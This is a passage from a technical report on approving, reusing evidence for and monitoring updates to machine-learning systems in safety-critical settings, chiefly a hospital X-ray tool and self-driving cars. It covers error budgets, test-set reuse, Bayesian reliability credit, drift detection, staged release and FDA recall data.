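| Bad Approval Count | Compare with every approved version, and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 78% | 80% |
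| Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios | As above, but allow more risk after a proven improvement | 78% | 80% |

Reset accepted almost nine updates on average in the first simulation and lost about 7 points on both measures. The Baseline policy, which compares each update with the original model, prevented this loss but did badly in the second simulation. The original model there was weak, so once better versions had replaced it, almost any later decline still looked acceptable by comparison. Baseline accepted more than 40 versions and lost much of the improvement.

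The FDA advises comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one, but these comparisons can miss a gradual decline. If the X-ray tool improved from 90% to 95%, a series of small losses could take it back to 90% without any version falling far below its predecessor or below the original. The maker should also compare each update with the best version it has released.

The two policies with error limits slow improvement somewhat. When every proposed update was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was about 75% under the Bad Approval Count policy, 77% under Reset and 79% under Blind. That is a modest loss in exchange for preventing a steady decline. The policies also depend on the relative quality of the models staying stable. When it changed over time, they approved versions that looked better for a while and then became worse. They also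 cannot control errors indefinitely without rejecting too many good updates, so Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could carry out a thorough review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

### Spending an error budget

An error budget limits the total chance of a wrong acceptance across a series of updates. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the budget equally among the tests. The X-ray tool's change plan allows five updates before a new submission. If each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of accepting at least one of five unacceptable updates is about 23%. Allowing 1% per test keeps the total to 5% or less. However, *z*_α rises from 1.645 to 2.326, and the paired test needs about 1,250 diseased patients instead of 770. For 20 updates, at 0.25% each, it needs about 1,660.

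The maker can give a larger share of the budget to the update it expects to matter most, provided it decides this before seeing the results. When an update passes, the maker can also carry its share forward to later tests, which makes those tests easier to pass. Statisticians have shown that certain rules for carrying shares forward keep the total error within its limit. A maker whose updates are mostly good therefore faces easier tests than one that keeps submitting bad ones.

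A budget works only if every attempt counts against it. If the maker tries four candidates on the test data and reports only the one that passed, it has used four shares of the budget but recorded only one. The test log should therefore list every version run on the test images, including those that failed.

### Using the same test data again

Because diseased patients are hard to find, the maker will want to use the same 770 for the next update. The test results can then influence the next model, even if no test image enters the training data. If a version fails, the maker adjusts the training and tries again. Repeating this leads to overfitting to the test set, since some adjustments will raise the score only because of peculiarities in those 770 images.

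Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing test data can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the test records because they had used those records to choose the variables.

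Their remedy is a reusable holdout, a test set that the developer can query only through a program called Thresholdout. For each model, the program compares the score on the training data with the score on the hidden test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

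The drawback is the amount of data required. The number of test cases needed for the mathematical guarantee grows with ln(*m*/β)/τ², where *m* is the number of questions, β the allowed chance of failure and τ the allowed error in the answers. For 20 questions answered to within 2 percentage points, with a 5% chance of failure, this formula gives about 15,000, and the constants in the proof raise the requirement much further. The hospital would need more than 20 years to see even 15,000 diseased patients.

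In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) looked for a method suited to medical data. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. In one simulation, a developer tried 50 modifications of a model that was already perfect for its task, so every change made it worse. Testing each on the same 100 cases with a 10% error rate led to at least one bad approval 75% of the time. By the last test, the model appeared to have improved when it had actually deteriorated.

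The team's solution is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. Because each earlier answer was either yes or no, the tests of five updates can take place in only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations. Dividing the 5% error budget among all 31 protects the developer however it reacts to the answers. For the X-ray tool, this needs about 1,800 diseased patients, who can be reused for all five updates. Collecting new patients for each update, with a 1% error rate per test, would take 1,250 each time, or 6,250 in total.

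Recycling the budget and allowing for the similarity between successive models made the method less wasteful. In a simulation with 15 possible updates, the plain correction approved two on average, while the improved methods approved 4.5 to 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order in a test on real intensive-care records, although the differences were smaller.

Evidence from public benchmarks suggests that reusing a test set often causes less overfitting than the theory would allow. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes choosing training settings by their test scores as common practice. Yet when researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused image collections, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, largely because the new images differed from the old ones. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) adds that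 most of the improvements on the original test sets carried over to the new ones.

One explanation is that researchers mostly react to clear new records and ignore small differences, so the test set influences them less than it could. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several scores. With a single score, the amount of test data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, *k*. As the number of scores increases, the growth can approach √*k*. For 10,000 submissions, ignoring constants, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100.

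Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the benchmark revealed only new overall records, this entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. That rose to 95% when the benchmark revealed the task-by-task scores of every entry that no earlier one had beaten. These attacks were deliberate, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. A maker with five updates has far fewer chances to overfit, unless it also uses the test set for daily development.

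Their result complicates subgroup testing, because a maker that sees separate scores for every scanner, age group and type of error learns much more about the test set than one that sees only a pass or fail. If an independent body held the X-ray images, as suggested earlier, it could check all the subgroups privately and return a single answer. If an update failed and the maker needed to know why, the body could release the images that the new version got wrong, remove them from the test set and replace them with new cases of the same kinds. Taking the replacements from current scanners would also keep the test set up to date.

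## Reusing old evidence for a new version

Testing each update of the X-ray tool on hundreds of new patients is slow, and much of the maker's original evidence does not depend on the model's weights. The maker can use the assurance case to work out which evidence is still valid, but only if the case links every claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that evidence depends on.

### Finding what a change touches

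Part of the X-ray tool's case might look like this after the maker retrains the model for the new scanner:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Status after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool finds at least 90% of patients with the disease | Test on old-scanner images | Old weights, old scanner | Invalid |
| It returns a result within a minute | Timing test | Same size of network, same chip | Valid |
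| It attaches each result to the right patient | Software tests and service record | Same serving software | Valid |
| Radiologists notice its flags | Trial with radiologists | About 12 flags a day | Uncertain until the maker measures false alarms |

Once the change impact analysis has sorted the claims, engineers gather new evidence only for the invalid and uncertain ones. The overall claim, that the tool is safe to use at this hospital, depends on all four, so it remains unresolved until the engineers finish.

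In practice the links are often missing. *ACCESS* (2024), which proposes software for managing assurance cases, cites a study in which engineers handled the effects of changes mostly by hand, sometimes with no record of what depended on what. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) argues that a computer can trace these effects if the case is written in a formal language. But the computer can follow only recorded links. If nobody had written down that the radiologists' trial assumed about 12 flags a day, the last claim in the table would appear unaffected.

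### Transfer assurance

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York propose a way to reuse old evidence for new versions of machine learning models. They start from AMLAS, York's earlier method for building the safety case of a learned component. AMLAS has six stages, covering the scope of the safety work, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A retrained model would normally go through all six again, but transfer assurance aims to repeat only the activities that the change affects.

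In the first step, developers complete AMLAS, search the finished case for conditions that would undermine it if they changed, and build a monitor for each one. For example, if a speech recogniser's case is based on training data from adults, a monitor should detect other voices. York also describes an object classifier that is 87% accurate and meets a certain object once every 10 hours, so it makes about 1.3 errors on that object per 100 hours. If the object becomes three times as common, the errors triple even though the model is as accurate as before, so the monitor counts how often the object appears.

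The second step begins when a monitor raises an alert or a developer wants to improve the model. York expects people who understand the safety case, not software, to assess the effect on it and write an impact report. The answer may be to restrict where the system operates rather than retrain it. If retraining is necessary, the team plans it together with the new assurance work, so that as much as possible stays fixed.

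In the third step, the team retrains the model, repeats the affected parts of AMLAS, updates the monitors and redeploys the system. If the model has to recognise a new type of object, for instance, the team must justify the new images and labels but may not need to re-examine the old ones.

The name comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others. Keeping layers fixed saves only some of the assurance work. Suppose the X-ray network calculates *h*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is the fixed early layers and *h* is the retrained later ones. The early layers process every image *x* exactly as before, but the later layers can still change any patient's score. The maker can keep its evidence about *g*, but has to test the final scores again.

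Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly assuring a model that learns incrementally. They also lack guidance on when to collect more data and when to restrict the system's use. They illustrate the process with short examples and have not yet tried it on a working system.

### Rebuilding the argument automatically

The robot project by Abeywickrama and colleagues, described earlier, borrows its approach to updates from ReASSURE, a method that Murphy, Carwehl and others published in 2025. ReASSURE identifies the parts of an assurance case that an update or a persistent alert affects. Each piece of evidence has a label, written at the design stage, that estimates the cost of producing it again. In the robot project's version, engineers collect the changes, monitor logs and incident reports, sort the claims, and decide which to repair first based on cost and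 importance for safety. They then choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review for each.

So far the project has built software for one part of the design stage. The robot patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation rises and stops when radiation reaches a critical level. Engineers describe the robot in a mathematical model and list the properties they care about, such as the probability that it enters a forbidden zone. When they save a revised list, a plug-in recalculates the results and rewrites the matching part of the argument. They still have to link the results of a second checking tool and add the labels for costs and monitors by hand.

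The method suits this robot because the model of its safety controller has only 209 states, so the checking tool can examine all of them. Checking every possible input to a neural network is not feasible, since even a 10-by-10-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions. The project has left learned components for later. Incremental certification is mostly still a plan elsewhere, too. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, propose demonstrating it for military systems between 2027 and 2029.

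### Whether a change can be contained

Both methods save work only if the change leaves some claims unaffected. A clear boundary between components can make this believable. In the X-ray tool, the network outputs only a score, and separate software attaches that score to the patient's record, so even a badly retrained network cannot mix up two patients.

Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a contract for each such boundary. The contract would state the conditions the learned component needs, what its outputs mean and how it reports uncertainty. Engineers would update it along with the model and the data. A retrained model can still change what its outputs mean while keeping their format, as may happen with the X-ray tool's scores.

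An independent safety monitor, which can override the main system, also limits how much engineers must prove again after a change. The robot's safety controller ignores navigation commands when radiation is high, so engineers can replace the navigation software without redoing the proof that the controller orders a stop. However, they cannot reuse evidence about the share of errors that a monitor catches. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it protects. Suppose a car's driving software makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles and the monitor catches 99 of them. A retrained version makes only 50 over the same distance, but they are of less familiar kinds and the monitor catches 45. The number of uncaught errors rises from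 one to five, even though the driving software makes half as many errors.

A network usually has no internal boundary between functions, so retraining the whole model invalidates the argument that functions nobody meant to change will behave as before. Picardi and colleagues assert that even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects, but they did not measure this. Cacioli's comparison of language models, described earlier, gives their claim some support. Bishop and colleagues add that repeated attempts to fix a learned system may make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

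Where a boundary does exist, a small doubt about it can outweigh everything else. Strigini (2025) gives a calculation about safety proofs that applies here too. Engineers claim that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but there is a 10% chance that their argument is wrong, in which case it fails once in 100. The overall risk is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. It is therefore worth repeating at least a short test of the functions that an update should not have affected.

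### What a failure-free record proves

Experience in service is another kind of evidence that a maker would like to keep. Suppose the X-ray tool has handled 73,000 images in a year, and staff have confirmed that it never attached a result to the wrong patient. The true rate of such errors could still be above zero. If each image has a probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, then the probability of *n* images without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so good a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

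(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the X-ray tool, it gives 3/73,000, or about one error in 24,000 images. The hospital can reasonably keep using this record because the retrained model runs on the same serving software.

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. They asked how far the cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. The rule of three gives

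*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Strigini (2021) reports RAND's practical equivalent: 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for 12.5 years.

Even a car that is safer than a human driver may fail this test. One twice as safe has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a fatality, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A single fatality raises the mileage needed for the same confidence to about 435 million.

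### What happens if each release resets the count

The calculation assumes that the car stays the same. If the company updates the driving software every three months and counts only the current version's miles, RAND's 100 cars provide about 5.5 million miles per version. With no fatalities, the upper bound is 3/5.5 million, or about 55 fatalities per 100 million miles, which is 50 times the human rate. After ten years the fleet would have driven about 219 million miles without a death, but the company could claim no lower a fatality rate for its latest version than for the first. To reach 275 million miles every three months, it would need about 5,000 cars driving nonstop.

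If the company adds up the miles of all 40 versions instead, it assumes that none was more dangerous than those before it. A bad update in the last month would barely change the total. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past experience only for an identical system used in identical conditions. They find this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability and the old record remains relevant. That may be true of a minor correction to ordinary code, but there is much less reason to believe it of a retrained network.

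### Partial credit for an earlier version

Bayesian statistics offers a middle way. An assessor starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate, called a prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. But nobody can justify a precise belief about every possible rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, then calculates the result for the least favourable prior that fits them.

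Take a single version of a car first. An assessor is 90% confident, from design reviews and simulation, that it causes at most one fatality in 10 billion miles. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than one in 100 million, which is roughly the human rate. The least favourable prior puts the other 10% of belief just above that limit, since a much worse car would soon reveal itself. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and need to reach 19 to 1. Each fatality-free mile raises them slightly, and after *n* miles they are

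9 × exp[(10⁻⁸ − 10⁻¹⁰) × *n*]

This reaches 19 when *n* is about 75 million. Bishop and colleagues quote 69 million miles for RAND's slightly easier target. Both figures are much lower than 275 million, but most of the reduction comes from the assessor's initial 90%.

Salako and colleagues extend the method to two versions by adding one more belief, that the new version is probably no worse than the old. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure of this and has the same 90% confidence in each version as before. In the least favourable case, the assessor's belief divides as follows:

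| Possibility | Initial belief | Effect of fatality-free miles by the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions are very safe | 85% | Consistent with it |
| The old one is almost perfect, the new one just over the limit | 5% | Consistent with it |
| Both are just over the limit | 5% | Gradually rule it out |
| The old one is terrible, the new one very safe | 5% | Rule it out at once |

The new version then needs this many fatality-free miles of its own, according to their formula:

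| Old version's fatality-free miles | Miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| None | 75 million |
| 1 million | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 275 million | 20 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A short record slightly increases the requirement, because it rules out the last possibility, in which the new version was very safe, and is weak evidence about the others. Longer records help a good deal, up to about 460 million miles. Beyond that the credit shrinks, because an extremely good record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and in the least favourable case the new version then exceeds the limit. Salako and colleagues explain that the assessor's stated beliefs do not exclude this combination, although it looks odd.

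The number of miles the new version must drive also depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. With 275 million miles from the old version, an assessor who is 95% sure needs another 20 million from the new one, while an assessor who is 96% sure needs none.

Salako and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an update does harm from how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. The case for reusing old evidence is strongest when an update only adds an independent monitor that can stop the vehicle, because the new version should then fail only in situations where the old one also failed. Retraining does not guarantee this. By the rule of three, a company would need about 75 past updates, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that no more than 4% of its updates do harm. It would also have to know that each of those updates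 was harmless, which for fatal accidents would take the hundreds of millions of miles of driving it was trying to avoid.

### A more modest claim

Bishop and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by asking only whether a fleet will get through its next period of operation without a mishap. If an assessor is initially 90% confident that the vehicles' design has no dangerous faults, then a year without mishaps supports 95% confidence in three more years with the same number of vehicles. If the fleet has been growing at a steady rate since it began, it will do that much driving in one more year. The company can therefore expand in stages, using the evidence from each stage to support the next.

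This method works best for simple vehicles in closed places, such as trucks in a mine. For cars on public roads, it covers only a short early period, because they are too complex for anyone to be that confident they have no dangerous faults. A single mishap caused by the design also removes all the confidence built up in the fleet.

Here too, an update normally resets the mile count to zero. But if the company can convincingly show that the update has not reduced safety, it may count the earlier versions' miles as the new version's own, and any error will be on the cautious side. The earlier method gives partial credit when the company is only fairly sure that safety has not fallen, but Bishop and colleagues have not yet worked out how to combine the two methods. They also call for case studies on how to choose the starting beliefs.

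### What the credit depends on

All these calculations assume that failures on different trips are independent and equally likely. If a test fleet drives the same quiet streets every day, a million miles may provide little more information than the first few thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when independence is in doubt, a longer run of successes can eventually lower confidence. This does not happen if the assessor can assign some probability to the software having no faults, which is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown system but hardly for a large neural network.

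Past trips must also resemble future ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, where the share of difficult situations falls from 14% to 9%. An assessor who is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous can use 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios in place of about 120 summer ones. This credit is fairly small for a change that should make driving easier, and the calculation does not yet cover a simultaneous software update.

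Finally, the old record has to be detailed enough to reuse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log doesn't distinguish these two kinds of failure, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. A company that hopes to reuse its record should therefore log the software version, the driving conditions and the type of every failure from the first release, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

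## Monitoring performance in service and acting on it

A detailed log also helps staff notice when a system gets worse even though nobody has deliberately changed it. Ordinary computer monitoring will not warn them because, as Nirujan and colleagues point out, a model's accuracy can fall while processor and memory use look normal. The X-ray tool would still return a score within a minute even if its scores became inaccurate.

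### What to watch

The hospital can check the tool's inputs and outputs on the same day. The inputs include the make of scanner, the brightness and resolution of the images, and the patients' ages. The outputs are the scores and the number of flags. Errors take longer to count, because someone first has to establish which patients had the disease.

Overrides are also worth recording. These are the flags that radiologists dismiss and the unflagged patients they diagnose anyway. They are hard to interpret, because a rise in dismissed flags may mean that the tool is raising more false alarms or that the radiologists have stopped looking carefully. One way to find out is to plant some errors and count how many the radiologists catch. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether an AI system may stay in use, would credit human review as a safeguard only after a test like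 this at a realistic workload.

Finally, the hospital should investigate individual incidents and check that the assumptions behind the approval, such as the number of flags a day, still hold.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

Here *x* is an image and *y* is whether the patient has the disease. In input drift, the mix of images, *p*(*x*), changes, but the probability of disease for a given image, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this covariate shift and give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. In concept drift, *p*(*y*|*x*) itself changes, so the correct answer for the same image is different.

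Software can detect input drift without knowing any diagnoses. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers often use drift as a substitute for accuracy because the correct answers are unavailable while the system is running. Drift is a poor substitute, however. If the hospital starts X-raying healthy people before routine operations, the mix of images changes and an input monitor raises an alarm, even though the tool still finds 90% of those with the disease.

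The tool can also get worse without triggering an alarm. Only 1% of patients have the disease, so even if all their images changed, 99% of the inputs would look the same as before. Concept drift may not change the images. Suppose new medical guidelines expand the definition of the disease to include an earlier stage, which adds 70 patients a year to the existing 730. If the tool finds 657 of the original group but only 14 of the new one, its sensitivity falls from 90% to 84%.

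Counting flags does not solve this problem. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, the tool would raise only 0.1 fewer flags a day than its usual 12 or so, and the hospital would need about 19 years of counts to detect the drop reliably. Even if the tool missed every patient with the disease, it would still raise about ten flags a day, within the limits of 8 and 16 in the maker's change plan. Those limits can catch a broken image feed or a badly wrong threshold, but the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to measure sensitivity.

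### How long it takes to detect a decline

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from *p*₀ = 90% to *p*₁ = 85%. It collects patients with a confirmed diagnosis and counts how many the tool found. The number it needs is

*n* = [*z*_α √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*_β √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

With a one-sided error of 5% and 80% power, *z*_α is 1.645 and *z*_β is 0.842, as before. This gives (0.494 + 0.301)² / 0.05², or about 250 patients. At two a day, collecting them takes about four months, provided the hospital learns every diagnosis. The hospital should raise the alarm if the tool missed 34 or more of the 250. It would expect 25 misses at 90% sensitivity and about 38 at 85%.

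The same formula gives the time for other declines:

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed patients needed | Time at two a day | Extra patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 | 2 years | 29 |
| 85% | 250 | 4 months | 13 |
| 80% | 70 | 5 weeks | 7 |
| 70% | 20 | 10 days | 4 |

A small decline therefore harms more patients than a large one before the hospital can detect it. The change plan's other rollback rule, more than 12 confirmed misses in a month, is meant for large failures. At 85% sensitivity, the tool would exceed that limit in only about one month in eight.

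The table assumes a single test on a fixed number of patients. If the hospital checked its running total every week and reacted whenever it looked bad, its false alarm rate would be far above 5%. A cumulative sum chart is better suited to continuous checking. To detect a decline in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, each missed patient adds ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.41, to a running score, and each patient found subtracts 0.057. The score never goes below zero. It tends to sink towards zero at 90% sensitivity and climb at 85%, and the hospital raises the alarm when the score passes a set limit. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection.

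### When diagnoses arrive late or never

If doctors take six months to confirm each diagnosis, the four-month test ends about ten months after the decline begins. By then the tool has missed about 30 extra patients instead of 13. The early figures also look too good, because doctors usually confirm the disease sooner in patients the tool flagged.

The hospital won't learn of every patient the tool missed, because some go elsewhere or never get a diagnosis. Suppose it follows up every flagged patient but learns of only a fifth of those missed. In a year at 90% sensitivity, it would count 657 patients found and about 15 missed, an apparent sensitivity of 98%. At 85%, the apparent figure would be just under 97%, so a five-point drop would look like a drop of little more than one point.

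The hospital could ask a second radiologist to re-read a sample of unflagged X-rays, but only about one in 940 of these belongs to a patient with the disease. Re-reading more of the images that scored just below the threshold would find more missed patients for the same effort. Staff would then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They would also still have to re-read some low-scoring images, because a new kind of failure might produce very low scores.

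Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was right. Suppose the intensive-care monitor in the FDA's example were approved to predict instability before it begins. The monitor warns about 100 patients, 80 of whom would become unstable without treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent 60 of the 80 cases. The records then show only 20 unstable patients, so 20% of the warnings appear to have been correct, when the true figure was 80%. A model retrained on those records would learn to ignore the signs that had prompted the treatment.

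The hospital may record the X-ray tool's mistakes as correct results. A radiologist who trusts the tool may clear an image because the tool didn't flag it, and the hospital then records that the two agreed. To check the tool independently, the hospital can have radiologists read a random sample of images before they see the tool's result.

### Shadow running and staged release

When a maker releases an update, it can limit the harm from an undetected fault by introducing the new version gradually. In shadow running, the new version processes real patients' images, but nobody treating them sees its results, so it cannot affect their care. The X-ray tool's change plan requires two weeks of shadow running at two hospitals. That covers about 5,600 images but only 56 patients with the disease, which is enough to detect a fall in sensitivity to about 79% but not to 85%. Shadow running is more useful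 for finding faults in the installation, because engineers can run the old version on the same images and investigate wherever the two versions disagree, without waiting for a diagnosis.

In a staged release, a few hospitals use the new version in patient care before the others receive it. Suppose 100 hospitals of the same size use the tool, an update lowers its sensitivity to 85%, and doctors take 30 days to confirm each diagnosis. If all 100 install the update at once, they collect 250 patients in just over a day but must wait another 30 days for confirmed diagnoses. By then, the update has caused about 310 extra missed diagnoses. If only ten hospitals install it, collecting 250 patients takes 13 days, but the update causes about 43 extra missed diagnoses before the results are confirmed.

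If diagnoses were immediate, the update would harm 13 patients under either approach, because the maker needs 250 cases to detect the problem. Staged release therefore helps most when errors are slow to appear. The remaining hospitals also provide a comparison. If sensitivity falls everywhere at the same time, the update is probably not the cause.

### From an alarm to an action

An alarm protects patients only if someone responds to it. Hodge and colleagues say developers should plan the response before deployment, including what to do immediately, how to assess the alarm's importance and how to correct the problem. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing systems rarely connect monitoring signals to the people accountable for acting on them.

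For the X-ray tool, the plan might look like this:

| Alarm | First check | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image comes from a child or an untested scanner | Patient and scanner details | Block the tool's result; a radiologist reads the image unaided | Automatic |
| Flags average below 8 or above 16 a day for a week | Recent updates, settings and mix of patients | Restore the previous version within 24 hours | Manufacturer |
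| Radiologists dismiss twice as many flags as usual | Second reading of a sample | Correct the false alarms or retrain staff | Head of radiology |
| The tool misses 34 of 250 confirmed patients | Missed images, by scanner and patient group | Restrict or suspend the tool | Clinical safety lead |
| A missed diagnosis causes serious harm | That patient's score and the version in use | Report it; suspend the tool if others are at risk | Medical director |

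Rolling back an update works only if the maker has kept the earlier version, along with the settings and software it needs. This is easiest for a company that runs the system on its own servers. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Rollback also requires that the update caused the problem. If the cause is a hospital's new scanner, the earlier version may perform just as badly.

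Restricting use does not always protect patients either. Srivastava's framework has five possible decisions: deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop. If a failure could cause serious harm, a restriction must include a tested control that prevents the harm from reaching people. Limiting the X-ray tool to a tenth of patients would put fewer people at risk but would not protect those whose images it still read. Limiting it to the old scanner would protect patients if only the new scanner's images caused problems.

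Someone also needs the authority to switch a system off. Marcus Schabacker, who leads the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has it before they introduce an AI tool. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026), which reports the speech, distinguishes between overriding a device immediately, suspending it across a whole unit and deciding to restart it. A radiologist can ignore one wrong flag, but restarting the tool should require evidence that the fault is fixed.

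### Evidence from recalls and incident reports

In the United States, a recall means removing or correcting a product that breaks the law the FDA enforces, so a company can sometimes carry one out with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices (6.3%). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices out of 903 (4.8%), using a slightly earlier cut-off date.

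Many recalls came early. In Lee's data, 43.4% occurred within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process. In Ren's data, the median time to recall was 458 days. This suggests that some faults were present from the start and that testing before clearance missed them. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In Ren's data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for other factors.

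The recorded causes of recalls provide little information about drift. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls among 878 AI devices. Software was the cause of 75 (46%), compared with 9% for 510(k) devices generally. Only seven were due to a change in the software or poor control of such changes, though companies were still investigating 37. None of the 42 categories of cause is for drift. Recalls are also a poor guide to gradual decline because someone must first notice a problem and trace it to the device. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their count would miss problems corrected that way.

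Reports of individual incidents have similar weaknesses. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The four largest product categories in their table account for 82% of the reports, which does not support their statement that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%. A system for identifying microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor together accounted for 594 reports, or 63%. These products were not necessarily the most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and their makers may have been more diligent about reporting.

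All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, so researchers could not check whether problems clustered at one hospital or followed an update. The form classifies events as malfunctions, injuries or deaths. A missed diagnosis may not look like any of these at the time, and a fall in performance from 90% to 85% can be detected only by counting results across many patients. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that device databases have no codes specific to AI, which makes the relevant reports hard to find.

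Some patients have been harmed. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, 16% of which described actual harm. This is a share of reports rather than of patients, so it doesn't show how common such harm is. The devices on the market have also changed since these studies. By 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 entries, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

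### Monitoring across hospitals

Pooling results from several hospitals makes detection much faster. Ten hospitals like the one in the example would see 250 patients with the disease in 13 days instead of four months. They would still need to examine each hospital's results separately, as the maker does with scanners.

The FDA has been looking for practical ways to do this. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until 1 December that year, it asked which measurements and data sources hospitals and companies use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The FDA was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. It said the request was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. In August 2026, the FDA again asked for views on monitoring after sale in a discussion paper on generative AI devices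 (FDA, 2026).

The agency has since hired ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December, and Schabacker had said in November that it was seeking American hospitals to take part. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project will analyse more than 12 months of data and publish dashboards, and that recruitment will last until March 2027. If so, results are unlikely before 2028. Clinicians can already report individual AI errors to ECRI's network for medical device problems, which it expanded for this purpose in August 2026.

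### Giving evidence an expiry date

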